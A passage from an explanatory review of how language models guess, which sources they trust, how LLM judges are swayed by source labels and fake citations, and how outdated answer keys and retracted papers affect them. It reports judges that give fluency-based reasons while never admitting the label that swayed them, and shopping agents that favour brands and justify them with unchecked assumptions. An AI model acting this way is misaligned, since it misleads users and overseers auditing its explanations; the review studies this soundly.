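| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 11.7 | −75.5 |
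| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | −19.7 | −138.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 | −29.7 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks last if only right answers count and first if each error subtracts 3 points. All four models score below zero in the last column, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would beat them. The comparison is a little unfair, because the questions didn't mention the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the question so that a model can adjust to it.

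### Objections to the argument

The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but it doesn't show what developers train for. In 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet left 75% of SimpleQA's questions unanswered and GPT-4o left 1%, although both companies worked in a field dominated by the same right-or-wrong tests. Right-or-wrong scoring evidently doesn't force a developer to build a model that guesses, though it makes a cautious model look worse.

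A threshold also depends on the model having a usable estimate of its own accuracy. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that they consistently overstated it. If a model puts its confidence at 90% but is right 60% of the time, it will answer under a 75% threshold and lose 0.6 points per question on average. This weakness is serious when the rule appears only in a test, but less serious in training, where the losses would train the model to answer less often.

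Mistakes in the key distort scores more when wrong answers are penalized. With a deduction of 3 points, the perfect model scores 95 − 15 = 80 on the test with five wrong keys. If 29% of the gold answers are wrong, roughly FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam, a model that is certain of the truth still has only a 71% chance of matching the key. With $t$ at 0.75, it would do best to answer nothing. A test therefore needs an audited key before it can use a high threshold.

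Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of $t$ is somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but that differs between a quiz and a prescription. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A small slip is penalized as much as a wild invention, and the scheme has no category for useful answers in between, such as "probably the early 1960s". SimpleQA's judge has the same limitation. A right answer that opens with doubts still gets full marks, and a wrong answer gets none even if it is heavily hedged.

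When a model searches the web and finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess. Models with search tools get nearly everything right on *SimpleQA Verified*, but the question writers found those answers on the web to begin with.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which learn the raters' preference for confident answers. If that is right, changing how tests are scored would remove only one of the incentives.

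### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis already deducts points for errors. As Artificial Analysis (2025) explains, AA-Omniscience gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with $t$ at 0.5. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

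*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports how often a model stated something false on the questions it did not get right. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of all questions correctly, but this rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. For every 100 questions asked, that is about 39 false answers from Grok 4 and 49 from GPT-5.

Current models differ much more. The figures for the two GPT models are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude and for Carbon at high effort are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

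| Model | Effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

A model can know a lot and still have a high guess rate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Fable answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. Those wrong answers are roughly 57% of the 21% it fails to answer correctly, and that share is its guess rate. Fable therefore has the best score even though it guesses about as often as Astra when it lacks an answer. A model can do this under a 1-point penalty if enough of its answers are right. At the other extreme, the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a guess rate of only 8%.

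The evidence that Google's low rates come from a training reward that penalises errors is only circumstantial. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's rise in the company's overall ranking to fewer hallucinations, so a developer who wants a high place has a reason to discourage guessing. OpenAI's rate also fell, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). These models differ in size, training text, fine-tuning examples and rewards all at once, so comparing the finished models can't separate those causes. Part of the variation doesn't come from training at all, since Carbon's rate nearly triples between medium and high effort with the same parameters. Carbon also has a higher rate than Argon at the same setting, and Franzen (2026) noted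 this difference between the two Google models in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*.

"Guess" is also an imprecise term. The error rate counts every wrong answer, including those to which a model assigns high probability because its training text repeated a misconception. It also counts true answers that conflict with a mistaken key. Rewarding models for admitting ignorance would do little to reduce either.

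Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model.

Readers usually can't identify a model's guesses by tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64%), but 40% of unhedged answers were wrong too.

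## Which sources finished models trust

When a model with a search tool finds pages that contradict one another, its answer depends on which page it follows. Researchers study this by changing the name or label on a source while leaving the text alone. Such tests can show that a finished model favours some sources over others, but not whether the preference came from pretraining text, curation or ratings, because all of these have already shaped the model.

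### Two tables about someone who never existed

Schuster and colleagues measured source preference, which is the change in an answer's probability when source names appear. They took tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or an organisation's headquarters, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables.

The sources are invented too. They include newspapers such as the Herald of a made-up town, government offices such as the town's civil registry, social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals with common American names. The researchers wanted to measure the preference for newspapers in general, and a real newspaper's political reputation would have affected the results.

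Each model receives every pair of tables in both orders, because many models are more likely to choose whichever comes first. Suppose that, without sources, a model gives table A's answer a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.20 when it comes second. When A is attributed to a government office and B to a private person, the probabilities rise to 0.90 and 0.50. The source preference is the average of the two increases, 0.10 and 0.30, which is +0.20. Subtracting the probabilities without sources corrects for position bias, but a strong bias still leaves less room for the source to affect the answer. Models with more position bias did show weaker source preferences, so the published figures are probably underestimates.

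The researchers tested 13 open models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred governments and newspapers to private people and social media users. Governments ranked first and newspapers second in the combined ranking. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while an academic title made only a slight difference.

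Nothing in the tables could settle the dispute, so a cautious model would decline to answer. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still picked a side most of the time, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking as before.

Schuster and colleagues believe that models absorb this ranking from human attitudes in their training text. That is plausible, but all 13 models had also been fine-tuned, and raters who liked answers based on official sources could have produced the same ranking.

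Ranking sources by type is a crude guide to which source is right. The paper cites a 1951 study in which Americans reading about atomic submarines found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

The same models stopped following the ranking when a weak source's table appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues tested one government table against a conflicting table from social media users in three ways. When two users each had their own copy of the conflicting table, source preference shifted by an average of 33.9 points, and every model favored the users. When both users' names stood above a single copy, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favored the government. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points.

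The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of people vouching for the claim. In the washing machine example, if a search returned three copies of the misprinted manual and one correct forum post, both the source type and the repetition would favour the misprint. Instructing models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

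The researchers had more success with training, though they tried it on only one small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They kept a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, and trained a second copy, the student, to match it. The teacher always saw two conflicting tables once each. The student saw the same tables, sometimes with one of them repeated, and training minimised

$$L = 0.2\,D(T_{\text{once}} \,\|\, S_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\,D(T_{\text{once}} \,\|\, S_{\text{repeated}})$$

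Here $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's answer probabilities, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the student's ordinary source preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer because a table is repeated.

Training used newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used governments and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced table when it conflicted with a government table from 45.9 points to 9.6. The preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The method would preserve a bad source preference just as well as a good one, since the student learns whatever the teacher already does.

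### Agents that choose news, hotels and products

Agents, which are models that search and select on a user's behalf, respond to the reputations of real sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which met higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and products. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with each other, while the smallest had weak ones.

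Some of these preferences make sense. Models chose a paper from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences look accidental. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given the service's name, and 53% when given its X handle.

Khan and colleagues also used articles on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected. Most models would pick a right-leaning article if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Part of the models' apparent preference for certain political content is therefore a preference for certain outlets.

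An instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect on the skew, and sometimes made it worse. But when the researchers told GPT-4.1 Nano to look for a low price among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48%. It seems easier to get a model to attend to something new than to disregard a source.

In these experiments the researchers supplied the options, but in *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 agents search the web themselves to answer 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and research papers. The agents included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agents may often choose a shop simply because its goods suit the request, so the researchers compared items that met the same requirements. A separate model checked whether items met the requirements without seeing the source, and agreed with human checkers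 about as well as they agreed with each other. The agents saw each list of results in every rotation, so each item appeared once in each position.

All 12 agents favoured Walmart, choosing its items an estimated 11 to 25 percentage points more often than those of an average source. Only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

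To find out how much these preferences could harm a user, Song and colleagues paired items that differed by one requirement and counted the cases in which an agent selected only one of the two. The table gives the median across agents and kinds of request.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
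| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

To test whether the source itself attracted the agents, the researchers swapped the sources on pairs of equally suitable items and left the titles and descriptions unchanged. In shopping, agents chose the same item 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it was attributed to a preferred source. The difference was 3 to 24 points for accommodation and 9 to 21 for research papers.

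A shop's name can matter to a purchase. A buyer may care about returns or delivery without mentioning them, so an item that meets one fewer requirement is not always the worse buy. But agents sometimes relied on assumptions instead of facts they could have checked. When a listing gave no price, they sometimes defended a preferred shop's product by saying the shop was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points, but agents still chose the preferred shop 59% to 94% of the time.

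### A fair reward can still favour a source

Song and colleagues then tested whether training could produce such a preference without any bias in the ratings. They invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and used direct preference optimisation to train three small models on 5,000 choices between two products. They always rewarded the product that better met the request, and varied only how often that product came from Kelto or its counterpart in the other pairs of shops. Afterwards the models chose between equally suitable products.

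| Share of better products from the target shop in training | Target shop chosen when products were equal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut because it helped predict the winner during training, and they kept using it even when it had no predictive value. Perfectly accurate raters could therefore give a model a source preference if one source was usually better in the examples they saw. Training on balanced examples can also remove a preference. The models initially chose Amazon over three rivals 54% to 63% of the time, and balanced training reduced this to between 50% and 52%.

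This establishes one possible route, but the evidence on whether commercial models took it is mixed. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models built on the same version of Llama 3.1, one fine-tuned by Meta and the other on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. This suggests that the preferences come from training after pretraining. Song and colleagues tested a similar pair, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, whose scores for 12 common sources differ by less than 3 points on average. This is consistent with the preferences coming from their shared pretraining, though most of the 12 agents in the study agreed about these sources anyway.

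To explain the ranking, Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of pretraining text. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. Frequency alone doesn't explain the ranking, though these counts don't separate praise from criticism.

A more direct test would measure one model's source preferences after each stage of training. The fully documented Olmo models would make this feasible. Schuster and colleagues included OLMo 2, but only the instruction-tuned version.

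### Exchanging HIGH and LOW

Some fact-checking systems attach a reliability label to every source they retrieve. Unlike the tags in training text, a model receives these labels only when it is answering. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes TRUSTSWAP, a test of the labels' effect.

The model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. It outputs a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough evidence), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes or no on whether it needs to search further. The researchers then swap the HIGH and LOW labels, leave the texts and source names unchanged, and run the model again. The model always picks its most probable next token, so chance can't change the result. The test covers 1,584 claims. The labels come from the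 ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check, a manual list of about 150 web domains, and rules based on domain endings, so each label reflects a judgement about a website made before anyone saw the claim.

When labels were lowered, the models' confidence fell and their requests to search for more evidence increased. The opposite happened when labels were raised. Each measure moved in the expected direction in 49 of 50 comparisons.

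Verdicts also changed. Su and colleagues count a flip when the verdict differs between the two runs, and they include only cases where the model's confidence reached 0.7 in at least one run. These are the flip rates on the largest set of claims, with a prompt that explains the labels but gives no advice.

| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | 8.9% |
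| Qwen3 8B | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning | 15.0% |
| Veri-R1, a 3B fact-checking model | 20.3% |

Across all three sets of claims and two prompts, the rate ranged from 4% to 23% for the Qwen3 models and from 16% to 50% for Veri-R1. (Veri-R1 had to work with an unfamiliar prompt format, so its figures may not reflect how it behaves in normal use.)

The reward in Su and colleagues' reinforcement learning depended on the format, the correct verdict and the citing of evidence, but not on labels. The larger model's flip rate still rose in all six combinations of claims and prompt, while the smaller model's results were mixed. The 311 training claims may have contributed, because the right answer was "refutes" for every claim with a LOW source, so the label could have served as a shortcut to the answer.

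But the Qwen3 models were already changing their verdicts before this training. They were finished chat models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their pretraining text from the effect of their developer's later training.

Models may give a reliability label little weight. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), an experiment with conflicting summaries, figures and forecasts, found that models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability.

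### Whether a label should change a verdict

Su and colleagues judge the models by whether they base the verdict on the evidence alone. The label may affect only a model's confidence and its decision to search. They argue that labels can be wrong, out of date or tampered with, and that a model can already express doubt through those two outputs. They accept that a rule allowing a system to abstain when it has only unreliable sources is also defensible.

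Probability theory gives some support to the more lenient rule. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before a single source supports it. The chance that the claim is true then equals how often the source is right. A fact-checker who commits only above 75% should answer "supports" if the source is right 95% of the time and "not enough information" if it is right 60% of the time. Lower reliability alone shouldn't lead to "refutes" unless the source is wrong more often than right.

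Most of the flips were of this defensible kind. In the smaller model after reinforcement learning, 78% were changes to or from "not enough information". For example, one claim was that ICE, the US immigration agency, had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's own website. When the figures' labels changed from HIGH to LOW, the verdict changed from "supports" to "not enough information".

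The choice of rule also determines whether reinforcement learning did harm, since training made the larger model worse by the strict rule but better by the lenient one. Changes involving abstention rose from 6.3% to 12.5% of confident cases, while reversals between "supports" and "refutes" fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

Reversals can be reasonable when sources disagree, though they are harder to defend. If a source that is right 95% of the time supports a claim and one that is right 60% of the time denies it, the claim is about 93% likely to be true. If the two reliabilities are swapped, the claim is about 93% likely to be false.

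Su and colleagues reply that 74% of the smaller model's reversals occurred where the evidence included HIGH sources and no LOW ones, so the swap lowered all the HIGH sources. They conclude that no weighing of sources by reliability could explain these reversals. That would be right if every source were HIGH, but the evidence could also include MEDIUM or UNKNOWN sources, which kept their labels and so gained weight relative to the HIGH ones. In one of the paper's examples, raising a Facebook post from LOW to HIGH reversed the verdict on a claim about social distancing at civil rights leader John Lewis's funeral, and the new verdict was correct.

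Stating the strict rule in the prompt raised the smaller trained model's flip rate from 8.9% to 20.0%. Almost all of this was abstention, and the same prompt advised the model to request more searches when it had only low-trust evidence. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could have followed the strict rule by itself.

To balance the labels in training, the researchers presented each claim twice, once with its labels exchanged, and rewarded the same verdict both times. This reduced the smaller model's flip rate from 8.9% to 7.8% without lowering its accuracy or its use of labels for confidence and searching. It had no detectable effect on the larger model, and nothing the researchers tried significantly reduced reversals.

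### Expert, human, model, unknown

Source labels also influence model judges. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence under each text attributed it to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels.

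GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 times in 100 when that answer was labelled as expert and the other as unknown, and 44 times when the labels were swapped. The 18-point difference is the effect of the label. The effect was 7 points for human against unknown, and 4 points each for human against model and model against unknown. The published ranking of expert over human over model over unknown is based on these differences. For stories, the largest effect was in Gemini, which favored the human label over the model label by 22 points.

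The top of this ranking is the least certain part. The researchers tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, on the everyday questions, and against an unknown source, so no judge compared an expert with an ordinary human. A 4-point effect is also a net change of only four verdicts.

Both judges explained their choices by citing clarity, fluency or completeness, and never mentioned a label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges, which mentioned the supposed author in at most 2% of explanations. A developer who audited a judge by reading its explanations would miss the effect.

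Other work suggests that the claimed level of expertise matters. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) used four levels of expertise on questions in science, law and medicine, and reports a hierarchy of influence. According to research reviewed in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), misleading endorsements do more damage as the stated expertise increases. Being able to check the facts doesn't always protect a judge from this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a program had correctly moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the program because a false note from an "expert" said it was faulty.

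Newer LLM judges also respond to labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on sets of story ideas that models had picked from a fixed list. Whether or not the label was true, the judges gave an average of about 4.9 out of 7 to sets labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 to those labelled as coming from "another language model". The labels named no company or model, so a brand's reputation in the training text can't explain the gap, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

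### Fake citations and unnecessary ones

A citation is another way to signal that an answer is authoritative. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) added an invented citation to one of two answers and recorded how often six model judges changed their choice. The judges also changed some choices when they compared the same answers twice, so the rate of change with the citation has to be compared with the rate without it.

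| Judge | Changed choice after a fake citation | Changed choice with no alteration | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 |

The fake citation clearly affected ChatGPT but had almost no effect on GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is approximate because the second column comes from a larger set of answers. Fake books and quotations influenced the judges more than fake web addresses did.

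In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect in one judge, GPT-4o mini. Adding real references on the general subject to the end of each answer cut the score by 49%. Spreading five to seven more closely matched references through each answer cut the score by 48%. The judge often described the citations as "unnecessary".

The two results can both be right. Ye and colleagues added a single citation to one answer of a pair, while Feuer and colleagues added several to every answer, on a test with many programming questions, where a list of references looks out of place. The added citations didn't win over GPT-4o mini, but that doesn't mean it checked the sources. In a related test by Feuer and colleagues, reversing an important fact in every answer reduced the score by only 13%, whereas a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. Irrelevant citations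 sway members of the public in a similar way.

### How a judge passes its preferences on

A judge's source preferences can enter the next model through its training data. Developers use judges to choose the better of two answers or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and the new model learns to produce what the judge favours.

Suppose a developer uses a judge that behaves like the median agent in Song and colleagues' searches. The judge prefers shop A to shop B, and each shop has the better product half the time. A fair judge would choose A's product in 50% of pairs, but this one chooses it in 83%, the average of 98% when A's product is better and 68% when it is worse. In the experiment with invented shops, a source that won 80% of training pairs later won 70% to 75% of ties in the newly trained model. A model trained on the judge's choices could therefore learn its preference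 for A even if the two shops were equally good. The comparison is only approximate, because the winning products in that experiment were in fact better.

The same could happen with factual answers. If a judge ranks sources as Schuster and colleagues' models did, it may prefer an answer about the drain hose that cites the manufacturer over one that cites a washing machine owner, even if the owner names the correct port. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen this preference, as it does any other bias in the reward. If the developer later used the new model as a judge, the preference could pass to a third model.

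Judges also influence which models developers keep. Feuer and colleagues compared three models before and after preference training. The judge's score rose for all three, in one case from 18.0 to 40.8, while accuracy on tests of world knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. A developer who relied on the judge's score would have chosen the less knowledgeable version each time.

A developer could remove source names before the judge reads the answers. Hiding web addresses and site names weakened the agents' preferences in Song and colleagues' tests. But without the names, the judge couldn't reward an answer for using good sources, so training would do less to teach the new model to distinguish a medical journal from a hoax site.

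## Labels and sources that go out of date

A gold answer can be right when somebody writes it and wrong a few years later. In the washing machine example, this could happen in three ways. The manufacturer could move the drain port on newer machines, which changes the machines themselves. It could correct the misprint in its manual, which changes only the evidence about them. Or the developer could tell raters to reject any answer that doesn't include a question about which model the owner has, which changes the standard for a good answer.

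None of these changes automatically updates the old labels. A gold answer to a question, or a rater's choice between two replies, stays the same until somebody edits the file, and the formulas for loss and reward don't account for its age. By the time the port moves, the person who wrote the label has probably left the project. When the manufacturer corrects its manual, it adds one new document, but the twenty pages that copied the misprint stay online. When a standard changes, old and new ratings can sit in the same file and look alike, as may have happened after Google told its raters to stop skipping unfamiliar subjects.

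After a fact changes, documents that state the old version can outnumber those that state the new one for years. Suppose 100 new pages a year state a fact for ten years, then the fact changes and 100 new pages a year state the new version. One year after the change, the training text holds 1,000 pages with the old answer and 100 with the new one, so a model that matched these frequencies would give the current answer a probability of about 9%. The two versions would become equally common only ten years after the change, or later if people kept copying the old pages.

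### Old answer keys and newer models

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how outdated five popular tests had become. One of them, SelfAware, still lists China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. In a sample of 150 questions, it found every question that human experts had marked as time-sensitive, and its overall accuracy was 90%. The researchers then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. A program searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini extracted an answer from the results. If Wikipedia didn't cover the point, a language model split the question into smaller ones, searched Google and judged whether it had found enough, trying up to 15 times. Wikipedia supplied only 22.3% of the answers. Experts checked 105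 retrieved answers and found that 89.5% were accurate.

They used three measures, all computed on the time-sensitive questions only. The Dataset Drift Score (DDS) is the share of gold answers that differ from the current fact. The Evaluation Misleading Rate (EMR) is the share of questions on which a model gives the current fact and the key marks it wrong. The Temporal Alignment Gap (TAG) compares a model's two possible scores:

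$$\text{TAG} = \text{share matching current facts} - \text{share matching the key}$$

A positive gap means that the old key makes the model look worse than it is. The table gives the published results, including the EMR for GPT-4o mini, which was the highest of the eight models on most of the tests.

| Test | Released | Time-sensitive questions | DDS | EMR, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% |
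| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% |

Two of the drift scores are inconsistent with the paper's other results. By the published figures, GPT-4o mini's answer matched both the answer key and the current fact on 60.7% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. The key must be current on those questions, so at most 39% of its answers can be out of date, but the published score is 64%. Similar arithmetic for Natural Questions gives at least 35%, but the published score is 24%. Both published scores match a different model's share of current answers to two decimal places, so they may be copying errors. The retrieval errors make all five drift scores somewhat uncertain, since a wrong search result makes a correct key look outdated.

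Even so, across the eight models, 8% to 24% of answers to time-sensitive questions were current but marked wrong because the key was outdated. The effect on a whole test is smaller because most questions have answers that don't change. GPT-4o mini would lose 0.4 points on TriviaQA and 4.5 on TruthfulQA. The older Llama 2 would lose 2.2 points on TruthfulQA, so an outdated key can narrow the gap between a newer model and an older one by about 2 points.

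The gap was positive in 28 of the 40 model-test combinations, and reached +14.9 points for GPT-4o mini on SelfAware. But an outdated answer key can also overstate a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B matched BoolQ's key 70.0% of the time and the current facts only 57.6% of the time. If a developer rewarded that model for matching the key, training would strengthen its outdated answers.

### Medical conclusions that later changed

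The published verdict on a treatment can change even when the treatment works as it always did. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected such cases from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews that gather and assess all the studies on a medical question. They used a language model to turn each of 16,501 review abstracts from 2000 to early 2024 into a question with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them, or a third. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512.

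In 2011, for instance, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help, though the benefit may be small and resistance is a risk. Changes like this, from uncertainty to a conclusion, were the most common, though a few went in the opposite direction.

Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory and gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. Vladika and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had memorised old medicine, but guessing at random among the three verdicts would produce the outdated one 33% of the time. Six models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones, each by less than 5 points, while Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the new ones. The models mostly seem to have learned little about either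 the old or the new verdicts on the disputed questions.

Results on the full set of questions are stronger evidence. The average score for reviews from each year after 2016 was lower than for any year up to 2016. The models' training text ran into 2023, so most of the newer reviews were published early enough that they could have been included. The researchers also searched Dolma, a public training corpus, for the title of every review, and found that newer titles appeared less often, with an almost steady decline by year of publication. Older reviews have had longer to spread through news stories, websites and later studies.

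How often a review appears can't fully explain the outdated verdicts, though. OLMo 2, which they say was trained on Dolma, had the lowest rate of outdated verdicts of all eight models.

### Models that have the new guideline in front of them

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update medical recommendations when given newer evidence. They used 1,709 changes to recommendations, taken from 308 pairs of older and newer clinical guidelines. GPT-5 extracted each change and then checked it against both texts in a separate step. Each model tested received the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline, and had to state what doctors should now do.

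GPT-5 also graded the answers on whether they reflected the change at all, whether they were clinically correct, and whether they fully incorporated the new guidance.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

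All 14 models reflected changes in their answers more often than they fully incorporated them. The gap was especially wide when one recommendation had replaced another. In those cases, Qwen3 4B reflected the change in 94.5% of answers and fully incorporated it in 41.1%.

Outdated advice accounts for at most a quarter of Qwen3 4B's incomplete answers. The model kept outdated content in 5.9% of all its answers and blended old and new advice in 4.5%. Most of the other incomplete answers left something out, such as a condition on who should get the treatment, or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Longer recommendations were much less likely to be reproduced in full, which suggests that part of the difficulty is restating detailed guidance completely, regardless of what earlier guidance said.

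Old content survived more often when a guideline had only strengthened or weakened a recommendation (10.7%) than when it had added a new one (3.0%). Changing a recommendation's strength leaves most of the old wording valid, so a model has to identify the few words that are out of date.

Omissions can matter as much as outdated advice. Two clinicians assessed 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers, a sample that deliberately overrepresented certain kinds of cases. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were also clinically wrong.

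### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, the retraction notice is usually a short separate document, and the abstract keeps circulating in its original wording. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual public attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, and the models' training text ran to mid-2024 or later. None of the models could search the web.

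OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of the papers as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%. The models did have some information about retractions, because all three identified the same 14 papers as retracted, and independent guesses at their rates would have produced less than one such case. However, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but the official notice concerned the origin of the materials and how the researchers had measured and processed the data.

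Thelwall ran the same test on 34,070 articles from eight journals, and only about 0.1% of the usable answers wrongly identified a sound article as retracted. Even that rate is too high to rely on a model's memory to filter out retracted papers. Suppose journals have retracted 200 of 100,000 papers. A model that catches 15% of the retracted papers would correctly flag 30, but it would also flag about 100 sound ones.

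The test may understate what the models had learned, because they often replied that the supplied text showed no sign of a retraction, as if the question were about the abstract. It also doesn't measure whether a model believes the paper's finding. A model could have learned from a dozen articles that the finding is false without connecting them to the title of the withdrawn paper.

### Taking a claim back out

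If a model has already learned an invalid claim, a developer can try to train it to forget. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested methods for doing so on claims from papers in Dolma, including 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$L = \log P(a_{\text{forget}} \mid q_{\text{forget}}) - \lambda \log P(a_{\text{keep}} \mid q_{\text{keep}})$$

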